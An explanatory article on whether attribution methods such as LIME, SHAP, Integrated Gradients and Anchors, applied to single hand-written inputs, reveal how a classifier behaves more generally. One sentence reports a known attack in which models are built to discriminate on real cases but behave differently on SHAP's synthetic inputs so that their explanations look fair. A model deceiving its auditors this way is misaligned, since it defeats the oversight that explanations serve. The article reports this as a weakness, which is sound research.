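# Do explanations of single crafted inputs tell us how a model behaves beyond its test data?

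## What is a local explanation, and why explain a sentence written by hand?

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for one input. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the explanation is usually a number for each word, measuring how far that word pushed the output one way or the other. People use these explanations because the models are too large to understand by reading their internals. Often they explain a *crafted input*, which a person writes to probe the model rather than taking it from the training or test data. They then draw a conclusion about how the model behaves in general, which is hard to justify. This problem is easiest to examine in text classifiers, but researchers who trace the inner computations of large language models on single prompts face it too.

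### What a test score measures

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a score for each label in a fixed set. Its developers collect texts that people have labeled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions mostly agree with those labels. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection for film reviews, contains 11,855 sentences labeled from very negative to very positive. Developers keep part of such a collection, the test set, out of training and use it to measure how often the finished model is right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained three small neural networks on the Treebank. The simplest got 85.0% of sentences right when choosing only between positive and negative.

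That figure estimates how often the network would be right on further sentences from the same source. The source is called the *test distribution*, and an input is *out of distribution* if the source would rarely or never produce it. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) uses a typical pair of test sets, with 1,583 held-out film reviews for the ordinary test and 4,750 short social-media posts, which differ from the reviews in topic, style and length, for the out-of-distribution test. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the difference between a model's performance on two such sets as a separate measure, the "ID-OOD Performance Gap".

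A classifier can do much worse on new text than on its test data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation of a single message made the reason fairly plain, because it showed that the prediction depended on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so the test score could not reveal the problem. A classifier can score well on held-out data for bad reasons, and a high score is weak evidence of how it will do on text from other sources.

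### Five ways to explain one output

Li and colleagues tried their networks on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting." Each of the main local methods would give every word in it an *attribution score*, a number for the word's contribution to the network's output. The methods differ in their definition of a contribution.

The oldest approach uses gradients. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change very slightly. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) describes the result as a ranking of the words that one would need to change least to change the score most. Word deletion is cruder and easier to picture. One removes "hate", runs the model again and records the difference. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) computes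 this difference as the relative change in the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the correct label.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the formula. The formula is a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one on some set of inputs.

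*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts from the model's expected output when no words are known, adds the words one at a time in every possible order, and scores each word by its average effect on the output. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the expected output and the actual one.

Illustrative figures from a tutorial by Zhou (2023), in *Post Hoc, Local and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, show why the order in which words are added or removed matters. A model gives "It's good and beautiful" a positive score of 0.95. Deleting "beautiful" lowers the score to 0.89, a difference of only 0.06. But adding "beautiful" to an empty sentence raises the score from 0.49 to 0.90, a difference of 0.41. Both differences are correct, and the first is smaller because "good" had already raised the score most of the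 way. SHAP averages over both situations.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. For text, the baseline might be an input of all zeros. The method is meant to fix a defect of the plain gradient. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays level after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1. Like SHAP, the method needs something to compare the input with, and the scores depend on that choice.

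### Local and global

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both global and local explanations as simple models that approximate a complex one. An explanation is *global* if the approximation is good over the whole region in which people intend to use the complex model, and *local* if it is good within some distance *r* of one chosen input. The definition does not specify how large *r* is.

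Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, make the relation between the two exact for explanations that name a few decisive features. Take a model $f$ that grants or refuses loans, and an applicant $x$ whom it refuses because of a low income. Let $K$ be the set of features that the explanation names, here just income. The local relevance of $K$ is the probability that a random applicant $z$ who shares those features with $x$ gets the same decision:

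$$\Pr_{z}\left[f(z)=f(x) \mid z_K = x_K\right].$$

For this applicant it may be close to 1, since almost anyone with the same income would be refused. The global relevance of $K$ is the average of this quantity when $x$ is also drawn at random from the population. Income alone may have low global relevance, because for many other applicants the decision depends on income and debt together.

One local explanation therefore supplies one term of an average. If a person made up $x$, and the population would hardly ever produce it, that term has almost no weight. The global pattern has to come from elsewhere, and in practice the reader tends to supply it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) notes that local explanations require users to infer broader patterns from individual examples.

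### Why people write the input themselves

The best reason to explain invented sentences, when thousands of real ones are available, is that the researcher can control how they differ. Li and colleagues began with "I hate the movie", added a neutral clause about having seen it last night, and then tried the version with the interesting plot. Any difference in the results must come from the added words, whereas real reviews seldom differ in only one respect. The same approach let them see an asymmetry in how their networks combined clauses. An unfavourable clause after "I like the movie" moved the network's internal representation of the sentence towards the negative region, but a favourable clause after "I hate the movie" barely moved it the other way.

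A person can also write cases that the test set lacks or has too few of. When Li, Monroe and Jurafsky looked for words whose deletion *improved* a network's predictions, they found irony and also praise for something that did not happen, as when a reviewer keeps thinking that he should be enjoying the film. They could find only sentences that were already in the Treebank, but anyone who needs more examples can write them.

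Handwritten sentences can also simply demonstrate a tool. Salesforce's *SHAP for sentiment analysis*, a documentation page for an explanation tool, runs SHAP on six made-up sentences. Most are like "best film ever", where a reader can check the scores by eye. One is "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", and the output Salesforce shows for it has the label POSITIVE. The classifier may be unable to handle sarcasm, but the only evidence so far is one oddly punctuated sentence written for a software manual.

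People who craft a sentence may also not notice how unusual it is. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) discusses a test set for classifiers that judge whether a statement is true. A language model generated its 245 statements as continuations of true ones. To a human reader, they look like the classifiers' other simple true-or-false sentences, but earlier work had found the classifiers much less accurate on them. A short, grammatical sentence about a film could be just as far from the reviews in a training set, and its writer would have no easy way of knowing.

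### Four scopes of a claim

Suppose one of the five methods gives "hate" the highest score in the sentence about the interesting plot. People would commonly report that the model "relies on the word *hate*". That phrase could mean any of four things, depending on its *scope*, the set of inputs it covers.

| Scope | The claim | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| This input | "Hate" did more than any other word to make the output for this sentence negative. | Tests of the explanation on this sentence |
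| Nearby inputs | It would still do so with "film" in place of "movie", or "clever" in place of "interesting". | The model's outputs on such variants |
| The test distribution | In sentences from film reviews, "hate" generally pushes the output towards negative. | A sample of held-out reviews |
| New kinds of input | "Hate" has the same effect in social-media posts. | A sample of posts |

Each row needs more evidence than the one before, and the explanation of the one sentence is direct evidence only for the first. A claim that holds at one scope may not hold at the next. "Hate" might dominate here but have very little effect in "I hate that it had to end", which is praise. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features with global importance may be unimportant in a local context, so "hate" could matter across film reviews in general and still have played no part in the output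 for this sentence.

### Faithful here, silent elsewhere

The first row raises the question of *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Most readers would accept a picture with "hate" in bright red, whatever the network had done with the word. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task, for a region of inputs, or for a single input.

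An explanation can fail even for the input it explains, as happened with the sentence about the interesting plot. In the simplest of the three networks, the gradient was large for the words of the second clause and small for those of the first, which contains "hate". Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the second clause alone, the network confidently labelled it positive, so the negative label must have come from the words with low scores. The gradient correctly measured the effect of tiny changes, but it would be a mistake to read it as showing which words determined the output.

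A faithful explanation of one prediction may carry no information about how the model behaves on other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of an "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but useless. They define an explanation as informative if it lets someone who already knows the prediction for one input rule out some way the model might behave on a random sample of other inputs.

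By this standard, many of the explanations people compute are uninformative. If we know only that a model's output has a gradient everywhere, then learning the exact gradient at one input rules out no pattern of predictions on the sample. We can take any such function that gives the right output at that input and bend it within a tiny neighbourhood until it has the required gradient there, without changing its predictions on the sample. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth, and show that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative. Explanations become informative once we also know that the model is simple in a suitable sense, for instance that its gradient cannot change faster than a certain rate or that its trees have limited depth.

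These theorems concern tabular data, such as loan applications, and Günther and colleagues leave text for later work. The standard is also strict, because it covers only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A trained film-review classifier presumably behaves much less erratically than the worst function the proofs allow, and Günther and colleagues regard local explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs. Still, with text too, confidence about how a model treats other sentences seems to require something besides the explanation, either prior knowledge of how the model varies or actual runs on those sentences.

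The newsgroup classifier is a good example of the second. An explanation of a single message raised the suspicion about "Posting", and a count over the training set and the score on fresh web pages confirmed it. Without such checks, the inference is as weak as judging a classifier's accuracy from one correct prediction. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *EXSUM* that a model guessing at random between two labels will get a prediction right half the time.

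## Which data does an explanation depend on?

The attribution scores for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" depend on more than the model and the sentence. To measure what "hate" contributed, a method has to compare the sentence with something that lacks "hate", and somebody has to choose what that is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed the main families of attribution methods and found that all of them require such a choice.

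### Where the other inputs enter

LIME's comparison inputs are shortened copies of the sentence. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reports that these copies lose half their words on average. Many copies of the nine-word sentence about the plot would be strings like "hate movie though interesting" or "I the the plot is". LIME gives the closest copies the most weight, but its linear formula still summarises the model's outputs on text that no reviewer would write.

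On text, SHAP usually deletes words too. On tables of data it fills the gaps from a *background dataset*, and here the dependence on other inputs is easiest to see. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. A credit model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP cannot simply leave the payment history out. It keeps some of the applicant's values and copies the rest from other people's rows. Write $S$ for the set of features it keeps, $x_S$ for the applicant's values of them, and $Z$ for a random row of the background data. The expected output when only $S$ is known is then

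$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the remaining features. SHAP's scores are averages of changes in $v$, so a different background can give different scores for the same applicant.

Hwang and colleagues measured how much the choice of background sample affects SHAP's explanations. They drew five samples of 100 rows, a size that SHAP's own tutorials often use, and explained the same predictions of the same trained network with each. On a large credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place about 96% of the time. Part of the disagreement may also come from other random steps inside SHAP, which the researchers could not fully control.

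A larger sample would remove much of this noise, but the scores would still depend on which people are in the background data. A bank that compares an applicant with all past applicants computes a different quantity from one that compares her only with successful applicants. Hwang and colleagues make a similar point about the popular shortcut of replacing the background data with a few cluster averages. Runs with this shortcut agree well with one another, but their top three features often differ from those obtained with the full training data. *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes dropping the background data and varying the features around the explained input instead, though someone must then decide how far to vary them.

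Integrated Gradients compares the input with a single baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write the score of feature $i$ as

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so they explain a difference between two outputs, and any feature with the same value in both inputs gets zero. Common baselines include an input of all zeros, the average input, a random training example and, for pictures, a blurred copy. With text, a zero baseline has the further oddity that the points along the line from $x'$ to $x$ are mixtures of numbers that match no actual words.

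The importance of the baseline seems to vary a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on an image classifier, Integrated Gradients had a quality score of 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one, where higher is better. But *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared several baselines on text, found little difference, and chose zeros. A common compromise is to average over many baselines drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce the dependence on any one baseline, but averaging still requires choosing which data to draw from.

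### Two features that always agree

An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows the problem precisely. Suppose the data have two features that are always equal, both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The model outputs the first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and does not use the second. We want Shapley values, the scores that SHAP approximates, for the output at $(1,1)$. The output there is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

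To compute them we need the expected output when we know only that the second feature is 1. One answer breaks the correlation. We hold the second feature at 1 and draw the first from the data as though the two were unrelated, which gives 0.5. Scores that rest on this answer are *marginal* Shapley values. The other answer respects the correlation. In the data the first feature is 1 whenever the second is, so the expected output is 1, and scores that rest on this are *conditional* Shapley values. In symbols, with $X$ a random case from the data,

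$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

The table gives the expected outputs and the resulting scores, for $(1,1)$ and also for the crafted input $(1,0)$, which the data never contain.

| | Marginal, (1,1) | Conditional, (1,1) | Marginal, (1,0) | Conditional, (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
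| First feature known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature known | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined; 1 if filled in |
| **Score of first feature** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **Score of second feature** | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

In the marginal calculation at $(1,1)$, adding the first feature raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes before or after the second, and adding the second never changes it. In the conditional calculation, whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, although the model uses only the first.

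At $(1,0)$ the marginal scores are still 0.5 and 0. The conditional scores require the average output over cases where the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, but there are no such cases, so that average is undefined. A programmer might sensibly fill in the model's actual output, which is 1. If the second feature is then added before the first, it lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0, and the first raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the first feature raises it from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.75 for the first feature and −0.25 for the second. These scores add up to 0.5, as they should, but they don't show that changing the second feature has no effect on the output.

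The −0.25 measures how misleading the second feature was, not a force inside the model. In the data, the output is always 0 when the second feature is 0, so someone who knew only that the crafted input's second feature was 0 would expect the wrong output.

Marginal scores also have a weakness, which this example does not show. Computing them at the ordinary input $(1,1)$ involves running the model at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A second model that multiplies the two features agrees with the first on all the data, since both output 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$. The conditional scores at $(1,1)$ are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models, while the marginal scores are 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0.25 and 0.25 for the second. The marginal scores reflect a real difference between the models, but the models differ only on inputs that never occur.

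That difference matters to someone studying crafted inputs, because at $(1,0)$ one model outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, and no conditional explanation of an ordinary input could have told them apart. The difference is a distraction for someone who cares only about inputs like the data.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations in the first place. They reason that a model is a program whose inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, we should set it ourselves and leave the others alone, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with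 better estimates of the conditional expectations.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Their first case is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. The conditional method gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does, and changing those features doesn't affect the prediction. In a health survey of 25,535 people, for example, it gave credit to body mass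 index in a model that did not have it as an input. Chen and colleagues note that this can help detect a model that depends indirectly on a deliberately excluded sensitive feature.

In their second case, Chen and colleagues use the model only to learn about the world. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a gene that matters biologically may play no part in the model. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores gave similar results when the researchers trained a model that spreads weight over correlated genes, which weakens the case for conditional scores. This approach took seconds, whereas the conditional computation took six hours.

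Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the conditional and marginal versions a "catch-22". The conditional version needs a second model of how the features relate to one another, and its scores depend on which features are listed. Adding an exact copy of a feature to the list changes the other features' scores, even though every prediction stays the same. The marginal version runs the model on impossible inputs. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, filling it in from another row almost always breaks that rule. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs there may not be sensible. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this, in which Slack and co-authors built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the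 artificial ones SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use the conditional or the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice unsettled and reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for decision trees, use the marginal version by default. Readers' preferences are a poor guide, because analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal method.

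For a crafted input, the marginal version seems the better choice if the claim is about what the model does. People who write inputs by hand often combine things that rarely occur together, and conditional expectations for such combinations are undefined or rest on very little data. But marginal scores still depend on the population the input is compared with. The 0.5 at $(1,0)$ is the difference between the model's output there and its average output on the data. The first feature would score 1 against a background of all zeros and 0 against a background of all ones, so any report of the score should include the background.

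### Sentences with words missing

Deleting words creates inputs that are more obviously impossible. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that gets the sentiment of every natural text right but gives the opposite answer for any text without a verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice." would flip its output. An explanation based on such deletions would make "was" look decisive, even though the flaw never affects natural text.

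They also measured how much deletions change a language model's representation of real text. They took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and deleted either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each. They then used BERT, a language model that many text classifiers of that period were built on, to turn each original and altered passage into a list of numbers. The Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another, was 4.1 between the originals and the passages missing a sentence, and 8.6 between the originals and the passages missing scattered words. They also trained a classifier to tell altered passages from originals. With most of the language models they tried, it did little better than chance when a whole sentence was missing, but it detected the loss of five words much more easily. The exception was RoBERTa, a variant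 of BERT, with which both kinds of deletion were detectable.

Deleting whole sentences may therefore be better for a long review, but it cannot be used on a single crafted sentence because nothing would be left to classify. Rychener and colleagues suggest that deleting words may be preferable for short texts such as tweets. Their distances are computed from BERT's internal numbers and do not measure how often a classifier is wrong on the shortened text.

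It is not obvious why unfamiliar inputs should make an explanation unreliable. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that if removing a word changes the output of one particular trained model, the cause of the change is unambiguous. They were therefore unconvinced by the usual complaint that nobody could tell whether a model's performance fell because information was missing or because the text looked strange.

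Hase and colleagues call some explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Readers expect attribution scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. But suppose we train a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explain its outputs by replacing each word with a mask token. Every score depends on the classifier's output for the mask token, which never appeared in training. That output comes from the model's random initial weights and from design choices that nobody meant to explain.

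They propose *Counterfactual Training* as a remedy. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text, with the same label but with most of the words removed at random, so that the model learns to handle missing words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models' inputs: cutting them out, replacing them with the mask token, replacing them with zeros, hiding them from the network's attention mechanism, and averaging over plausible substitutes. Hiding and masking reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking did. Averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.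 After Counterfactual Training, the differences between methods almost disappeared.

The retrained models also got worse scores on common measures of explanation quality. One such measure, how far a model's confidence falls when the supposedly important words are removed, dropped by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier scores were too high. A text full of gaps can easily push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme, so many words can appear to matter when they are removed. This is a good argument against comparing explanation methods on such scores alone. Counterfactual Training does not help much with explaining a model already in use, though, because it produces a new model and the explanations apply to that one.

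### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Pham and colleagues tested whether more natural text gives better explanations, with mixed results. Realistic replacements did not improve methods that remove one word at a time, because deleting a single word barely lowers a classifier's accuracy. They also introduced a new error. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT predicts the word "stepping" with a probability of 0.98, so replacement nearly always restores the same word, and the word's importance score stays near zero even if the classifier's weights are scrambled. Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes many words at once, on tests that retrain the classifier, but they did not bring its scores closer to human judgments of which words matter.

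Later work has improved both approaches. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trained classifiers on partly masked text with no loss of performance, whereas ordinary classifiers did worse on fully masked text than a rule that always picks the most common label. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a trained editor to rewrite the important words and found that the rewritten text stayed in-distribution for the language model under study. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining faithfulness to require both that attribution scores predict the effects of changes to the input and that the model has trained on inputs changed in that way.

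Most models have had no such training, and the best recent evidence on them comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*. They tested seven language models, all small by current standards, on four tasks. For each explanation, they kept the top fifth of the words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They then checked whether this preserved the model's original answer better than keeping randomly chosen words. For example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text, and the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". On their own, these two words score 0.72 and beat 92% of random choices. With filler words around them, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", they score 0.61 and beat only 68%. Whether the same two words count as a strong or weak explanation therefore depends on whether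 the other words are deleted or replaced.

Switching from deletion to replacement changed whether an explanation counted as better than chance in 5 of 28 comparisons. The largest gap was 44 percentage points, for a Llama model judging whether one sentence followed from another. Deletion sometimes made explanations look better than replacement did, but on long film reviews it made them look worse for most models, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves very little that resembles one. In 18 of 56 cases under deletion, the explanation's chosen words did worse than random ones. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting a result when they agree. This is sensible and takes little effort, although both tests use unnatural text and could in principle agree and both be wrong.

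Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, are more optimistic, concluding that the distortion caused by masking inputs is often superficial. They found that masked inputs tend to push predictions towards one class. For example, a classifier of brain scans switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture, with the tumour still in view. Without changing the classifier, they fitted a simple linear correction to its outputs so that predictions on masked inputs matched those on the originals as closely as possible. This often removed more of the skew than retraining did, on scans, tables of patient data and, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, medical exam questions.

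The result suggests the skew is easier to fix than Hase and colleagues supposed, but it does not fully answer their argument. The fitting procedure pulls predictions on masked inputs towards the original predictions even when the mask covers the evidence, so removing the skew towards one class does not show that each word's score is right. The correction also needs the model's numerical outputs, which some commercial services do not provide.

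All these remedies start from samples of real inputs, which is a further problem for crafted sentences. Counterfactual Training on film reviews teaches a classifier to handle film reviews with words missing. If someone writes a sentence unlike any review and then deletes half of it, the training covers neither the original sentence nor the shortened one.

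## How far around the input does an explanation hold?

Attribution scores that are right for one crafted sentence may be wrong for the same sentence with a word changed. An explanation's *region of validity* is the set of inputs on which it stays accurate, and most methods do not report this region.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, make the idea exact by treating a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. Here $x$ is the explained input, $R_x$ is a region that contains it, and $g_x$ is a simple rule that should match the model $f$ inside that region. Two numbers describe how good the pair is. The *local loss* is the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a random input $x'$ from the data, given that $x'$ falls in the region. The *local mass* is the probability that a random input falls in the region at all:

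$$L=\Pr_{x'}\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x') \mid x'\in R_x\right],\qquad \Lambda=\Pr_{x'}\left[x'\in R_x\right].$$

An explanation that covers only $x$ and repeats the model's label has a local loss of zero but is useless. At the other extreme, a rule that has to hold for all inputs must replace the model entirely, so it is unlikely to be simple.

Most methods give a rule without specifying the region where it holds. A gradient gives a linear formula that is accurate within some small distance of the input, but the method does not give that distance. LIME gives more weight to copies near the input, but it does not set a boundary beyond which its formula stops applying. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had to exclude SHAP from their analysis because it is unclear what region, or even what local rule, its scores correspond to.

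If the data contain nothing like a crafted sentence, the region around it may have a local mass of zero, which leaves the local loss undefined. One can then test the explanation on nearby inputs only by making some up, and the result will depend on how one does that.

### Rules that state their region

Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed a method in *Anchors* that gives a rule along with the region of inputs where it holds. *Anchors* describes a neural network that labels "This movie is not bad." as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive score, which is accurate for this sentence. But "not" does not push a sentence with "not good" towards positive. The LIME explanation does not show where it stops applying, so a reader might wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in other sentences.

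An *anchor* is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same label. For this sentence, the conditions are that "not" and "bad" both appear. If either word is missing, the anchor can't be used to predict the output.

The definitions use a *perturbation distribution* $D$, which is a way of producing random altered versions $z$ of the input. The *precision* of a rule $A$ is the share of altered versions satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered versions that satisfy the rule. Writing $A(z)=1$ when $z$ satisfies it,

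$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\right],\qquad \text{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[A(z)\right].$$

Suppose 250 out of 1,000 altered versions contain both "not" and "bad", and the network labels 240 of those positive. The coverage is then 25% and the precision is 96%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin want the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%.

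A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible rules, too many to test for a long text. The search therefore starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one word at a time. At each step, it must find the most precise extended rule with few runs of the model, much like finding the best of several slot machines in few pulls. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and runs the model on new samples for the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops sampling when the leader's lower limit is at least about as high as the rival's upper limit. The search keeps the ten best candidates at each step rather than one, because a word that does poorly by itself may belong to the best pair. Some rule always qualifies, because a rule that requires every word of the sentence has perfect precision.

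Both precision and coverage depend on $D$. For text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin replace words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The altered sentences are coherent and as long as the original. The 96% precision for "not" and "bad" was therefore measured on five-word sentences built like "This movie is not bad." Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe the anchor as applying whenever both words are in the sentence, which is broader than what they measured. A review that begins "Not only is the acting bad" also contains both words, but $D$ would never produce it. Likewise, coverage is the share of sentences drawn from $D$ that contain both words, not the share of film reviews that do. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the search, writes the distribution as $D_x$, which makes explicit that it changes with the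 explained input.

For tables of data, the altered versions come from real rows, so precision should carry over better to the test set. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on datasets about incomes, reoffending and loans, with three models for each. They computed anchors for validation cases and applied them to test cases. Average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, close to or above the 95% they had asked for. Applying LIME's formulas to every test case, however distant, gave the right label only 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But the typical anchor applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of the test set, depending on the data and the model. They did not run this test on text.

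They also asked 26 students to predict models' outputs on unseen cases and let them answer "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43.1% of cases and were right every time. Students who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89.2% of cases and were right on 68.3% of those, so they seem to have applied the explanation far too widely. After a second explanation, the students with anchors were no longer more accurate on this dataset, but on the reoffending data they were still right much more often than those with two LIME explanations.

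Anchors are least useful for inputs near a model's decision boundary. One man in the income data had a 57% predicted probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve facts in his record, so it would apply to hardly anyone else. This matters for crafted sentences because people often write them to be hard to classify.

### Searching for the region afterwards

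Another approach is to take an existing explanation and measure how far from the input it holds. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest cube around an input in which a given explanation stays accurate. To predict the model's output at a new point, they multiply the explanation's scores by that point's feature values, which lets them test SHAP as well as LIME. Accuracy at a point is 1 minus the gap between this prediction and the model's output, and in their main experiments they required it to be at least 0.75 everywhere in the cube.

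The algorithm looks for counterexamples, because no finite number of model runs can confirm that an explanation holds at every point. It picks a width, samples points in a cube of that width around the input, and checks the explanation on each. If they all pass, it tries a larger cube. If one fails, it tries a width halfway back to the last one that passed. For data with very many features, the best of the three sampling strategies concentrates on areas where accuracy has been lowest so far.

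The result is more reliable when the bad areas are larger. If accuracy is close to its worst value in a share $p$ of the cube, the probability that $Q$ uniformly random points all miss that share is at most $e^{-pQ}$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, a search with 1,000 points could miss it about 37% of the time, while a search with 10,000 points would miss it less than once in 20,000 searches.

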